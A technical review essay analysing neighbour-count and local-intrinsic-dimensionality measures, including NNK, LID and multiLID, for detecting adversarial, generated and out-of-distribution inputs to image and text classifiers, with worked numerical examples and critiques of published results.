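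The bound may also be uninformative for the kernel that Shekkizhar and Ortega used on CIFAR-10. The kernel's transformed vectors all have length 1, and none lies inside the hull of the others. If the first term refers to the hull in kernel space, the probability of falling outside it is one, so the first term is at its maximum.

A weaker statement does hold for single images. When m weights add up to one, Σ wᵢ² is at least 1/m. A prediction from two neighbours therefore keeps at least half of the noise variance, while one from twenty could keep as little as 5%, or nearly all of it if one neighbour has nearly all the weight. This matters only if the labels are noisy. If all the neighbours are correctly labelled trucks, one gives the same prediction as twenty.

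### The 2020 measurement

Step 4 comes from the CIFAR-10 experiment. Shekkizhar and Ortega took 640-entry embeddings from a Wide-ResNet-28-10, a network with 28 layers and ten times the basic width. The accuracy on real test images was 97.3%, or about 270 errors.

The comparison used three groups of images. The real images were CIFAR-10 photographs. The generated images came from a model that Song and Ermon published in 2019, a forerunner of today's diffusion models. It starts from noise and repeatedly changes the image in the direction that makes it more probable under the training distribution. The adversarial images were black-box examples from Croce and Hein's 2020 work, which an attacker can make without access to the network's weights.

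Shekkizhar and Ortega ran NNK on each image and recorded the neighbour count. They plotted the counts as normalised histograms, which give the share of each group at each count. On average, the real images had the most neighbours. They also show individual images beside the training images that NNK selected from 50 candidates. For some adversarial images, these neighbours belong to the wrong class.

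Shekkizhar and Ortega conjecture that adversarial and generated images fall in parts of the embedding space with few training images. The histograms are compatible with this but do not test it, because the 50 candidates can be near or far. A test would also need the distances to those candidates, or the number of training images within a fixed radius.

Shekkizhar and Ortega report the direction of the difference in neighbour counts but not its size. They give no mean counts, threshold for separating the groups, detection rate or significance test, so it is impossible to tell how useful the count would be for a single image. Suppose, for illustration, that real images had 20 neighbours on average and adversarial ones 17, and that the counts in both groups were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5. A threshold halfway between the means would catch 62% of the adversarial images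 and wrongly flag 38% of the real ones.

A significance test alone would not show whether neighbour counts are useful for detection either. With 10,000 images in each group and the same spread, a difference of only 0.2 neighbours would be nearly three times its standard error, so it would be statistically significant but useless for detection.

The experiment also covers only one network, one dataset, one generator and one source of attacks, and generators have improved greatly since 2019. It would have been more informative with neighbour counts for the 270 or so real images that the classifier gets wrong, and for real images with harmless noise added. If those counts were also low, a low count would indicate difficult or unusual images in general, with no special connection to attacks or generators.

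The claim became less prominent in later work. The abstract of the 2020 preprint ends with a sentence about adversarial and generated images. The conference version, *Model selection and explainability in neural networks using a polytope interpolation framework* (Shekkizhar and Ortega, 2021), keeps most of that abstract but drops the sentence, perhaps only for reasons of space or emphasis.

No one appears to have published a replication of the neighbour counts. Shekkizhar's *Research Statement* reviews several years of work with NNK, including image graphs, data summaries and comparisons between networks. He cites the 2020 preprint under the question of whether people can trust a network that small perturbations mislead, but does not mention repeating the counts with other networks or images.

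### Misclassified points and their neighbours

If the theorem explained the measurement, the misclassified points in the theorem should have low neighbour counts. These points lie close to a mislabelled training image, and that one image largely determines their predictions, but this does not make their neighbour counts low.

In simplicial interpolation, the count cannot be used to distinguish these points. Almost every point inside a triangle gets its prediction from all three corners, whether or not it is in the misclassified quarter. In d dimensions, almost every point gets its prediction from d + 1 corners.

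NNK can select different numbers of neighbours for different images, so it needs its own example. Put the image under test at (0, 0) and two correctly labelled training images at (−1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5). A third training image, which is mislabelled, is either very close to the test image, at (0.1, 0), or farther away, at (1, 0). With a Gaussian kernel and σ = 1, the results are:

| | Mislabelled image at (0.1, 0) | Mislabelled image at (1, 0) |
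|---|---|---|
| Neighbour count | 3 | 3 |
| Normalised weight of the mislabelled image | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| Normalised weight of each correct image | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| Prediction | wrong | right |
| Share of label-noise variance that remains (Σ wᵢ²) | 0.83 | 0.36 |

The count is three in both columns, although the prediction changes from wrong to right. The count drops to one if the test image reaches the mislabelled one, but at a distance of 0.1 it is still three. The two correctly labelled images still count because they lie on the other side of the test image and help to correct the small remaining difference. The columns differ in how the weight is divided. Theorem 5.1 therefore gives a reason to look for predictions that depend on one dominant neighbour, and the sum of squared weights would detect those better than the neighbour count.

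The theory and the measurement also apply in different spaces. The theorem and the bounds assume that training and test points come from the same distribution. This may be true of the original pictures, but the network learned its embedding from the training labels. A network that has fitted a truck labelled "frog" has usually moved that truck's embedding to the frogs' side of the boundary, where its neighbours may well be frogs. An altered photograph that ends up beside it could then have plenty of neighbours, nearly all frogs, and NNK would give a well-supported but wrong answer.

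The theorem is even less relevant to generated images, because it concerns inputs that a classifier gets wrong, and a classifier may label a generated truck correctly. Nothing in the work on noisy labels predicts that such an image should have few neighbours, so the histogram for generated images is an observation that no theory predicted.

Shekkizhar has since written that NNK neighbours span the local tangent space, the flat space that touches the data manifold at a given point, and he uses them to estimate intrinsic dimension. The counts can therefore also be read as reflecting the number of directions in which the nearby training images spread out. An image could then have a low count in a crowded part of the embedding space if the training images there vary in only a few ways.

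## What makes a neighbour count fall

A neighbour count can be low because the nearby training images vary in only a few ways, because the test image duplicates a training image, or because the test image lies beyond the edge of the training data. Only in the last case is the test image poorly supported.

### Six training points on a line

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a training set consists of six points on a horizontal line in the plane, at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±2.5. All six are candidates, and the kernel is Gaussian with σ = 1. NNK then gives these results for four test points:

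| Test point | Neighbour count | Sum of raw weights | Squared reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the line at 0 | 2 | 1.10 | 0.03 |
| One unit above 0 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| On the line at 4 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| Exactly on a training point | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For the test point at 0, the training points at ±0.5 each have a similarity to it of exp(−0.125) = 0.88, and a similarity to each other of exp(−0.5) = 0.61. Their weights are equal by symmetry, so the first optimality condition becomes θ(1 + 0.61) = 0.88, which gives θ = 0.55. The weighted pair has a similarity of 0.41 to the training point at 1.5, but the test point's similarity to it is 0.32, so the remainder has a negative dot product with that candidate and NNK rejects it. It rejects the other three candidates for the same reason. Because the remainder is at right angles to every selected neighbour, the squared error is 1 minus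 the sum of each neighbour's weight times its similarity to the test point, or 1 − 2 × 0.55 × 0.88 = 0.03.

For the test point at 4, only the training point at 2.5 remains. Its weight equals its similarity, 0.325, and the squared error is 1 − 0.325² = 0.89.

The test point at 4 and the exact copy have the same count, although their errors are the largest and smallest in the table. The count is also the same at 0 and one unit above it, where the error is about 21 times as large. Along the line, the count drops from two to one at 2.5 and stays at one beyond that, although the error at 2.51 is only 0.0001.

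Bolević and colleagues write that non-negative weights keep the interpolation within a local convex region of the data manifold. This describes the position of the neighbours' weighted average, not of the test point. The average is at 0 for the test point one unit above the line, and at 2.5 for the test point at 4.

### Moving straight off the data

The unchanged count above the line is an instance of a general rule for the Gaussian kernel. Let x be a test point in a flat subspace that contains all the candidates, and let x′ be the point reached by moving a distance h from x at right angles to that subspace. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance to every candidate grows by the same amount, h². Every similarity to the test point therefore shrinks by the same factor:

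K(x′, x_j) = c K(x, x_j), where c = exp(−h²/2σ²).

The similarities among the candidates stay the same, so the weights for x′ minimise

1 − 2c θᵀK_x + θᵀKθ.

Now write θ = cη. Since c is positive, θ is non-negative exactly when η is. The expression becomes

(1 − c²) + c² (1 − 2ηᵀK_x + ηᵀKη).

The second bracket is the original objective for x, so the best η is the list of weights for x. Each weight for x′ is c times the corresponding weight for x. Positive weights stay positive and zeros stay zero, so the count does not change. Dividing by the sum cancels c, so the normalised weights and the predicted label do not change either. Only the raw weights and the error change. The squared error rises from E to 1 − c²(1 − E). One unit above the line, c is 0.61, the two weights fall from 0.55 to 0.33, and the error rises to 0.64.

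The rule eventually fails when a numerical cutoff is applied. With the cutoff of 10⁻⁸ from Shekkizhar and Ortega's 2019 graph experiments, the count in the example would drop from two to zero about six units above the line.

The assumption of a flat subspace is not very restrictive, because any 50 candidates lie in a flat subspace of at most 49 dimensions. A 640-entry embedding has at least 591 directions perpendicular to that subspace. Moving a test image in any of those directions leaves its Gaussian neighbour count unchanged as long as the search returns the same 50 candidates. A longer move can bring other training images into the candidate set, and the count may then rise or fall.

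The data manifold, unlike this flat subspace, may be curved, and moving off a curved surface can raise the neighbour count. Suppose six training points are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, again with σ = 1. A test point on the circle, midway between two of them, has two neighbours and a squared error of 0.05. At the centre of the circle, the error rises to 0.21, but all six training points are neighbours.

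The rule is not exact for the kernel ½(1 + cosine), which Shekkizhar and Ortega used on CIFAR-10. Moving off a flat subspace through the origin multiplies every cosine by the same factor but leaves the kernel's constant ½ unchanged. Suppose the training points are (1, 0, 0), (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, −0.6, 0), and a test point starts on the first and moves straight up. With a Gaussian kernel, its neighbour count would stay at one. With the cosine kernel, the count is one at the start, three at any height between 0 and 0.75, and two from 0.75 upwards. At a height of 0.48, the normalised weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The raw weights still add up to one, so the move can't be detected from their sum, but the squared error has risen from 0 to about 0.095.

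Given these results, a small displacement straight off the surface of natural images would not by itself explain a lower count, even if adversarial examples lay just off that surface in the embedding, as they are commonly pictured to in image space. Shekkizhar and Ortega conjecture instead that adversarial images come from changes along "extrapolating" directions, towards mislabelled samples. The test point at 4, with its low count and high error, corresponds to this case. Shekkizhar and Ortega report the counts for their adversarial images but not the errors, which would have helped to test the conjecture.

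### Edges, copies and dimension

The count falls at the edge of the data because training points lie on only one side. An image with a low count may be only slightly beyond the edge and still be reconstructed well, so a low count does not show how far beyond the edge an image is.

An exact copy of a training image has a count of one and no error, but the count for a near-copy depends on the direction in which it differs from the original. A test point at 2.49 on the line has two neighbours, although the training point at 2.5 has 99% of the normalised weight. A test point 0.1 off the line, directly above the training point at 0.5, has exactly one neighbour and a squared error of 0.01. Images from a generative model that reproduces its training data could therefore have low counts because they are too close to that data.

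A low local dimension can lower the count even in the middle of well-sampled data. Suppose a square grid of 36 training points and a cubic grid of 216 use the same six positions as the line for each coordinate. A test point at the centre has two neighbours on the line, four in the square and eight in the cube. The squared reconstruction errors are 0.03, 0.06 and 0.09 respectively, so the test point with the fewest neighbours has the best reconstruction.

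Recording the error and the neighbours' weights alongside the count can help explain why the count is low. A high error suggests extrapolation, while an error near zero with almost all the weight on one neighbour suggests a copy. If the error is low but several neighbours share the weight, a low local dimension is more likely. However, an image slightly beyond the edge looks like a copy on all three measures. The distance to the nearest training image does not distinguish the two either, but the directions of the other candidates would show that they all lie on one side. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) orders such points differently because it uses the ratios of neighbour distances and ignores direction.

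### Local dimension at several scales

*The Geometry of Self-supervised Learning Models and its Impact on Transfer Learning* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2022) uses the neighbour count to estimate local dimension. The researchers compared 14 image networks trained without labels. Most of these were trained to give altered copies of the same picture similar embeddings. For each picture in ImageNet's validation set, the researchers made 50 altered copies by cropping, rotating or recolouring it, and ran NNK on the embeddings. They also ran it on pictures of the same class.

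Two versions of a network called SimCLR had lower counts than the others. Cosentino and colleagues infer that SimCLR projects pictures onto a lower-dimensional subspace. The count therefore depends on both the data and how much the network compresses it. They used the plain cosine kernel, for which the invariance rule is exact if the flat subspace passes through the origin.

The neighbour count is related to dimension but not equal to it. In one dimension, the test point at 0 has two neighbours. In the three-dimensional cubic grid, a test point at the centre of a cell has eight neighbours, but one that takes the place of a removed training point has six.

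Hurtado, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2022), in *Study of Manifold Geometry Using Multiscale Non-Negative Kernel Graphs*, point out that the count varies with how the points were sampled and with whether a point is at the edge or in the middle of the manifold. They start from an NNK graph, which links every data point to its NNK neighbours. To estimate dimension, they apply principal component analysis to each point's neighbours, which finds the directions in which the neighbours vary most and measures the variance along each. They count only directions with at least a tenth of the largest variance. In the cubic grid, this gives a dimension of three for both the eight neighbours and the six.

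Hurtado and colleagues tested the NNK method on ten artificial datasets of known dimension. It was correct on eight, but gave 1 for a two-dimensional surface and 8 for a six-dimensional one. DANCo, an established estimator, was within 0.2 of the true value on nine of the ten. On computer-rendered images of a face that varied in three ways, the NNK method gave 3 and DANCo gave 4. Hurtado and colleagues say a fuller benchmark is needed, and ten artificial datasets are too few to rank the methods.

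A surface can have a different dimension at different scales. A thin, noisy sheet looks three-dimensional from very close and two-dimensional from farther away, and a tightly rolled one may look three-dimensional again from farther still. With ordinary nearest neighbours, a larger k captures the surface at a larger scale, but this hardly works for NNK because its neighbour count levels off as k grows. A larger σ alone does not work either, because it makes nearby points almost identical in kernel space, so NNK keeps only one of them.

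Hurtado and colleagues therefore thin out the data as they increase σ. At each step they replace the two closest points with their midpoint and rebuild the graph. "Closest" can mean the pair with the smallest distance or the pair with the largest NNK weight. When points are merged by distance, dense regions merge first and differences in density disappear. Merging by NNK weight preserved these differences better, judging by the diameters of the neighbourhoods (the largest distance between two selected neighbours).

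A test for curvature compared the directions spanned by the neighbours of different points. On a flat artificial surface, the angles between these sets of directions were almost the same for adjacent points as for random pairs. On a curved surface, the directions were similar for adjacent points but not for random pairs.

No comparable analysis of the CIFAR-10 counts appears to exist. Such an analysis could show whether real images have more neighbours because their surroundings have more dimensions, and whether they still have more neighbours than adversarial and generated images at coarser scales.

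### Reconstruction error as a detector

Shekkizhar and Ortega suggested in 2020 that the reconstruction error could serve as a distance between new data and the training data. They wrote that the error might reflect noise or a lack of examples in some directions. They proposed using it to detect a change in the source of the data.

Gulati, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection through Soft Clustering with Non-Negative Kernel Regression*, put a version of this idea into practice for text. Out-of-distribution inputs are those that come from a different source than the training data. Storing and searching the whole training set is expensive, so their method, NNK-Means, first summarises it in a smaller set of cluster centres. It alternates between two steps:

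1. Rebuild each training text's embedding from its nearest centres, using NNK weights.
2. Recompute the centres so that these weights give the smallest total error.

A new text is then scored by how badly the centres reconstruct it. The neighbour count plays no part in the score.

Three of the four datasets were newsgroup posts (20 Newsgroups), questions to a bank (Banking77) and requests to a digital assistant (CLINC150). For 20 Newsgroups and Banking77, Gulati and colleagues trained on a quarter, half or three quarters of the classes and treated the rest as out-of-distribution. CLINC150 includes its own out-of-scope requests. The embeddings came from Sentence-BERT, a language model with 82 million parameters, usually after further training on the known classes.

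They measured performance mainly by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen out-of-distribution text a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random guessing gives 50%. The table compares NNK-Means with the distance to the nearest training text and with k-means, which assigns each text to a single centre. None of the three methods uses class labels for detection.

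| Dataset | Embedding | NNK-Means | Nearest text | k-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups, quarter of classes known | further trained | 79.2% | 78.5% | 78.8% |
| 20 Newsgroups, quarter of classes known | original | 75.5% | 71.8% | 70.4% |
| Banking77, quarter of classes known | further trained | 93.4% | 93.2% | 93.2% |
| CLINC150 | further trained | 98.2% | 97.9% | 97.9% |

With further-trained embeddings, NNK-Means gained less than one percentage point over the nearest-text distance, and k-means beat NNK-Means on 20 Newsgroups when half or three quarters of the classes were known. The distance probably captures most of the useful information in those embeddings. With the original embedding, NNK-Means gained almost four points, which suggests that the arrangement of the neighbours can add useful information. But NNK-Means also replaces individual texts with centres, so the comparison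 does not isolate the effect of the arrangement.

The savings in storage and time were much larger. On CLINC150, NNK-Means kept 2,000 centres instead of 15,000 training texts and scored the test set in 0.60 seconds, compared with 7.01 for the nearest-text search. A variant that removes rarely used centres kept fewer than 100 on 20 Newsgroups, with a similar AUROC.

A detector with a respectable AUROC can still misjudge many individual inputs. On 20 Newsgroups with a quarter of the classes known, a threshold that correctly classified 95% of one group misjudged about 70% of the other. On CLINC150, the corresponding figure was about 9%.

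The held-out classes were ordinary English texts on other topics. Nobody had altered them to fool the detector, and the tests included no images, so the results do not carry over directly to adversarial or generated images.

Some of the reconstruction errors show why the method struggled with the newsgroup posts. One of the known classes consisted of items for sale, and a post from it offering to take unwanted beekeeping equipment had an error of 0.44. A post from a medical group, which the detector should have flagged as out-of-distribution, had an error of only 0.20. It advertised amplifier boards for recording brain and heart signals. It read like the sales posts in the training data, and the centres reconstructed it better than the beekeeping post.

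## Adversarial images measured by neighbour distance and local dimension

Most neighbour-based detectors of adversarial images take the test image's distances to its k nearest reference images, r₁ ≤ r₂ ≤ … ≤ r_k, and reduce them to a single number. They do not reconstruct the image, and they ignore the directions of its neighbours, whereas NNK selects neighbours largely by direction.

### Distance and density

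Three common measures describe how crowded the data are around an image.

- The mean distance to k neighbours is (r₁ + … + r_k)/k. It is large where the data are sparse.
- The number of neighbours within a radius is the number of reference images at distance R or less, for some chosen R. It has no upper limit like k and is not the NNK neighbour count.
- Kernel density is the average Gaussian kernel value, exp(−d²/2σ²), between the image and the reference images. It is a smoothed version of the radius measure: an image much closer than σ adds almost 1 to the sum, and a distant one adds almost nothing.

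All three depend on the scale of the embedding, so a threshold chosen for one network may be useless for another. When Ma and colleagues tuned the bandwidth σ for detecting attacks, the best value was 3.79 for handwritten digits (MNIST), 1.0 for house numbers (SVHN) and 0.26 for CIFAR-10.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

LID measures how quickly neighbours accumulate as the search widens. The volume of an m-dimensional ball is proportional to r^m, so doubling the radius multiplies it by 2 on a line, 4 in a plane and 8 in ordinary space. The volumes of two balls with the same centre therefore reveal the dimension:

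m = ln(V₂/V₁) / ln(r₂/r₁).

LID replaces volume with F(r), the probability that a randomly drawn data point lies within distance r of the test image. As the two radii approach each other, the formula becomes r F′(r)/F(r), and LID is the limit of this expression as r shrinks to zero. If F(r) is proportional to r^m, the LID is m.

Nobody knows F for photographs, so Ma and colleagues use an estimate based on neighbour distances:

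LID ≈ −[(1/k) Σ ln(r_i/r_k)]⁻¹.

The logarithms follow from the power law. If F(r) is proportional to r^m, a neighbour within distance r_k has probability t^m of lying within distance t·r_k, for t between 0 and 1. The average of −ln(r_i/r_k) is then 1/m, so its reciprocal is m. The estimate uses only ratios of distances, so doubling every distance doesn't change it.

The LID estimate is noisy when it uses few neighbours. *Unfolding Local Growth Rate Estimates for (Almost) Perfect Adversarial Detection* (Lorenz, Keuper and Keuper, 2023) gives its variance as the squared LID divided by the number of neighbours. With 20 neighbours, the standard deviation is 22% of the LID, or nearly 6 for an LID of 26.

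In Ma and colleagues' constructed example, the normal and adversarial points tie on all three density measures but have LIDs of 1.53 and 4.36. At an LID of 1.53, a typical neighbour (by geometric mean) is 52% as far away as the farthest one, and at 4.36 it is 80% as far. The normal point has some neighbours very close and others well out, while the adversarial point's neighbours are all at similar distances. With 50 neighbours, the standard deviations of the LID estimates are about 0.2 and 0.6, so noise is unlikely to explain the gap. The example shows that LID can separate points that density cannot, but not how often this happens with real images.

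### Ma and colleagues' experiments

Ma and colleagues tested LID on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, using a small convolutional network for each. They attacked correctly classified test images and also made noisy copies of them, with random changes as large as those of the attack. A useful detector should flag the attacked images but not the originals or the noisy copies.

They estimated LID at every layer of the network (26 layers for CIFAR-10). To save time, they searched for neighbours in random batches of 100 normal images rather than the whole dataset, using the 20 nearest neighbours for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and the 30 nearest for SVHN. They then scored each image with a logistic regression, which adds up the layers' LIDs with learned weights.

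The table shows AUROC on CIFAR-10. An AUROC of 50% is no better than guessing. The comparison methods are kernel density and dropout uncertainty, which measures how much the prediction varies when the network randomly switches off some of its units.

| Attack | Kernel density | Dropout uncertainty | LID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient method, one step | 64.9% | 70.5% | 82.4% |
| Iterative, stops once the label changes | 68.4% | 81.6% | 82.5% |
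| Iterative, fixed number of steps | 98.7% | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| JSMA, changes a few influential pixels | 85.8% | 87.4% | 95.9% |
| Optimisation-based (Carlini and Wagner) | 91.4% | 91.4% | 98.9% |

LID had the highest AUROC for all 15 combinations of dataset and attack, even when compared with a detector that combined kernel density and dropout uncertainty. The margin ranged from 14 percentage points for the fast gradient method on MNIST to almost nothing for the fixed-step attack on SVHN. None of the attacks in the table was designed to evade the detector, but a real attacker may know about it.

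Adversarial images have higher LID mainly in the late layers of the network. On CIFAR-10, LID in the convolutional layers did not separate attacked images from the others. It began to separate them in the fully connected layers and did so best in the final layer, which outputs the ten class probabilities.

The comparison is not quite like for like, because Ma and colleagues leave a normal image out of the batch used to estimate its LID, while the batch for an adversarial image still contains its unaltered original. That original can be very close in early layers. If an image has an LID of 5 with 20 neighbours, replacing one neighbour with an original at a hundredth of the distance to the farthest lowers the LID to about 2.4. This cannot explain the whole result, because the noisy copies also have their originals in the batch and the detector still told them apart from the attacked images.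 But a deployed detector would not normally have the original of an attacked image.

### Higher LID and fewer neighbours

Shekkizhar and Ortega found that adversarial images have fewer non-negative kernel (NNK) neighbours, while Ma and colleagues found that they have higher local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). These results are compatible, even though the neighbour count tends to rise with the dimension of the surrounding data. LID rises when a point leaves the surface on which the data lie, while the neighbour count falls when a point passes the edge of that surface.

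The six training points on a line from the earlier neighbour-count example show both effects. Here k = 6, so every measure uses all six points.

| Test point | Mean distance | Training points within 2 | LID | NNK neighbour count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the line at 0 | 1.5 | 4 | 1.4 | 2 |
| One unit above 0 | 1.9 | 4 | 2.3 | 2 |
| Five units above 0 | 5.3 | 0 | 17 | 2 |
| On the line at 4 | 4.0 | 1 | 1.7 | 1 |
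| Five units above 4 | 6.5 | 0 | 4.2 | 1 |

Moving straight up from 0 raises the LID from 1.4 to 17 without changing the neighbour count. Moving along the line to 4, past the last training point, halves the count but barely raises the LID. A point moved both ways, as in the last row, has a higher LID and fewer neighbours than the point at 0. Mean distance rises with either move, so it cannot distinguish between them.

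An LID of 17 cannot be the number of directions in which the data vary, since the whole example takes place in a plane. It reflects the fact that all six distances are nearly equal. Suppose that data fill a flat m-dimensional surface evenly and that the test point is at height h above it. A ball of radius r around the point covers a disc of radius √(r² − h²) on the surface, so F(r) is proportional to (r² − h²)^(m/2). The growth rate at radius r is then

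m r²/(r² − h²).

This is close to m when r is much larger than h. At r = 2h it is 1.33m, and at r = 1.1h it is 5.8m. Strictly, the limit that defines LID does not exist for such a point, because there are no data at distances below h. The estimate instead reflects the point's height relative to the size of its neighbourhood.

The example shows that the two findings can both be true of the same image, but not that adversarial images actually are both off the surface and past its edge. No published experiment appears to have measured LID and the NNK count on the same attacked images. The two studies also used different networks and attacks. Ma and colleagues chose 20 or 30 neighbours from 100 images, whereas Shekkizhar and Ortega chose 50 from the training set.

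According to Ma and colleagues, LID is higher because an attack can change every pixel and so can move the image off the low-dimensional surface on which the original lies. The attacked image's neighbours then probably come from several surfaces, such as those of different classes, which together span more dimensions than any one surface does.

The small batches complicate the second step. A batch of 100 CIFAR-10 images contains about ten from each class, so the 20 nearest neighbours of a normal image must include about ten from other classes. Normal and adversarial images probably differ in how far away their neighbours are. Suppose a normal image has ten neighbours from its own class at a tenth of the distance to the farthest neighbour, and ten others all at that farthest distance. Its LID is 0.87. If an attack moves the image between classes, so that the nearer ten are at 70% of the farthest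 distance, its LID is 5.6. On this reading, a high LID in the last layers mostly indicates that the image is not close to any one class.

### Perturbation size

Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2021), in *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for a mathematical reason why LID should rise with the size of an attack. They consider an original image a, its attacked version b and a normal reference image c. Let s be the distance from b to a, and y the distance from b to c, with s smaller than y. Apart from a small correction, their upper and lower bounds on the LID of b are both

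ln(F(y)/F(s)) / ln(y/s),

where F gives the share of data within a given distance of b. This is the two-ball formula again, with one ball reaching to the original and the other to the reference image.

A larger attack brings both y/s and F(y)/F(s) closer to 1. The first change shrinks the denominator, which raises the LID, while the second shrinks the numerator, which lowers it. If the data fill m dimensions evenly around b, the two effects cancel and the expression equals m for an attack of any size. The theorem therefore does not prove that larger attacks raise LID; whether they do depends on how the data are distributed around the attacked image.

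In an experiment, Weerasinghe and colleagues moved 50 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 in the direction that raised the classifier's error, and both the bounds on LID and the estimated LID rose with distance. The moves were up to 2.5 times the distance from the original to the reference image, far more than an imperceptible attack would allow. For very small moves, the bounds became numerically unstable. The result supports LID as a sign of large displacements, but most practical attacks make only small ones.

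High LID may also make an image easier to attack. Weerasinghe and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Amsaleg and colleagues that smaller perturbations are enough to change the neighbour ranking of points with higher LID. If the number of neighbours within radius r grows as r^m, reaching the 100th neighbour instead of the first means multiplying the radius by 100^(1/m), which is 2.5 when m is 5 but only 1.10 when m is 50. When m is high, a small change to an image can therefore replace most of its nearest neighbours.

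### Attacks that LID misses

Ma and colleagues used the optimisation-based attack at its lowest confidence setting, so it stopped as soon as the wrong class scored highest. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) varied this setting in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces of Adversarial Examples*, and added a related attack, EAD, which favours changes with a small total size across all pixels. They trained each detector on the same attack and setting used to test it.

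On CIFAR-10 at the lowest confidence, the detectors caught 89% of the images from the original attack, but only 65% of those from one version of EAD and 43% of those from the other. The two versions differ only in how they pick the final image from the successful ones.

Higher confidence generally made detection harder. For the original attack, the detection rate fell from 89% to 65% to 43% as the confidence setting rose from 0 to 10 to 20. This fits the idea that LID mainly detects images that lie between classes, since a high-confidence attack pushes an image well into the wrong class. The first version of EAD fits less well, because its detection rate rose from 43% to 60% before falling to 47%. Training on a mixture of confidence settings did not help, and the detectors caught less than 45% of the images from each attack.

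Lu and colleagues also made attacks on one network and tried them on another. On CIFAR-10, the LID detectors flagged only 1% to 23% of these transferred images. These low rates do not clearly show that the detectors failed, because most of the images did not fool the second network. Without any detector, that network classified 69% to 96% of them correctly, and the 1% detection rate comes from the setting with 96%.

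The MNIST figures are stronger evidence of a weakness. At the highest confidence setting, the second network classified fewer than 6% of the transferred images correctly, and the detectors caught only 31% to 36%. A different threshold might have caught more attacks but also raised more false alarms, and Lu and colleagues do not report how many normal images the detectors flagged at the thresholds used.

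### Keeping the distances separate

LID is the reciprocal of the average of k log-ratios, so different patterns of neighbour distances can give the same LID. With four neighbours, log-ratios of 2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0 give an LID of 1.67, and so do 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0. One neighbour is much closer than the rest in the first pattern, while three are equally close in the second.

multiLID, the method that others later used on generated images, comes from Lorenz and colleagues. It keeps the k values −ln(r_i/r_k) as separate features for each layer. With 13 layers and 20 neighbours, each image has 260 features instead of 13. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, classifies the image from these features.

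The tests covered six attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with two networks for each of the CIFAR datasets. Plain LID's AUROC ranged from 56% to 100%. On ImageNet, it was 100% for three of the iterative attacks but about 60% for DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label. multiLID scored 100.0% in every case.

Separating the distances accounts for much of the gain. On CIFAR-10, with the same three layers and logistic regression, it raised AUROC on four attacks from between 74% and 90% to at least 98.7%. Choosing better layers also helped, raising AUROC with plain LID to between 93% and 99.8%.

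Perfect scores are somewhat suspicious, particularly for attacks that plain LID barely detects. One possible explanation is that the reference batches still contained the originals of the attacked images, so that one unusually close neighbour identified every attack. Lorenz and colleagues' plot for the fast gradient attack is evidence against this, because it shows relatively closer nearest neighbours for the clean images. The test sets were also small, and zero errors on 400 images is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.75%.

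Lorenz and colleagues do not claim to have solved the problem, because they evaluated each attack separately with fixed settings. This matters because in their tests of plain LID on CIFAR-10 with the larger network, a logistic regression trained on the fast gradient attack did no better than guessing on the other five attacks. Ma and colleagues' detector, trained on the same kind of attack, scored between 82% and 93% on the other attacks they tested. Ma and colleagues used a different network and rescaled the features of each new attack to fit the training data, which may have helped.

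On ImageNet, a logistic regression detector trained on DeepFool had an AUROC of 0.3% on projected gradient descent, a standard iterative attack. A score that far below 50% means the detector ranked nearly all the attacked images as less suspicious than the normal ones. The two attacks must shift LID in largely opposite ways, at least in the layers that mattered to this detector, so adversarial images do not always have higher LID than normal ones.

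### Measurements since 2025

Researchers still use LID, though increasingly as a baseline or in new settings. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) compares its own detector with LID on attacks against CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet classifiers. *GradID* (2025) points out that LID requires access to a network's intermediate layers, and estimates the dimension of gradients instead. *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (2026) tracks LID through the layers of two speech networks. It also compares adversarial changes with harmless ones of the same strength, a control that serves the same purpose as Ma and colleagues' noisy copies.

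*GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies distance, density and local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) to models that embed images and text in a shared space. It also uses Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an embedding is from the average, giving more weight to directions in which embeddings naturally vary little. Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues argue that attacks move embeddings farther, on average, from a randomly chosen clean embedding, and interpret this as movement off the manifold.

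Greater average distance does not by itself show that. The average squared distance from a point to random clean data equals its squared distance from their mean plus the data's total variance, so it depends only on how far the point is from the mean. If the data lie evenly on a circle of radius 1, the centre of the circle is off the data but has an average squared distance of 1, compared with 2 for a point on the circle. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' argument also relies on embeddings concentrating in a few directions. They found this concentration to be stronger in image-text models than in an ordinary ImageNet classifier, so the argument may not carry over to CIFAR-10 classifiers.

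### Distance as a sign of vulnerability

Distance from the training data can also be measured before any attack, to find which normal images are easiest to attack. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, did this for networks that had been adversarially trained, that is, trained on attacked images generated during training. For each test image, they calculated the mean distance to its five nearest training images in an embedding. They then attacked the images that the network classified correctly.

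On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, the attack tended to succeed more often on images farther from the training data. The trend was similar for embeddings from ordinary and adversarially trained networks, and on CIFAR-10 it also held with 10, 100 or 1,000 neighbours. Zhang and colleagues found that kernel density worked poorly in embeddings with hundreds of dimensions.

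This supports the idea that sparse regions are more dangerous and counts against Peng and Yang's theory that attacks exploit nearby noisy training points. But distance may not be the cause, because images far from the training data may also be unusual or close to a class boundary, and either could make them easier to attack.

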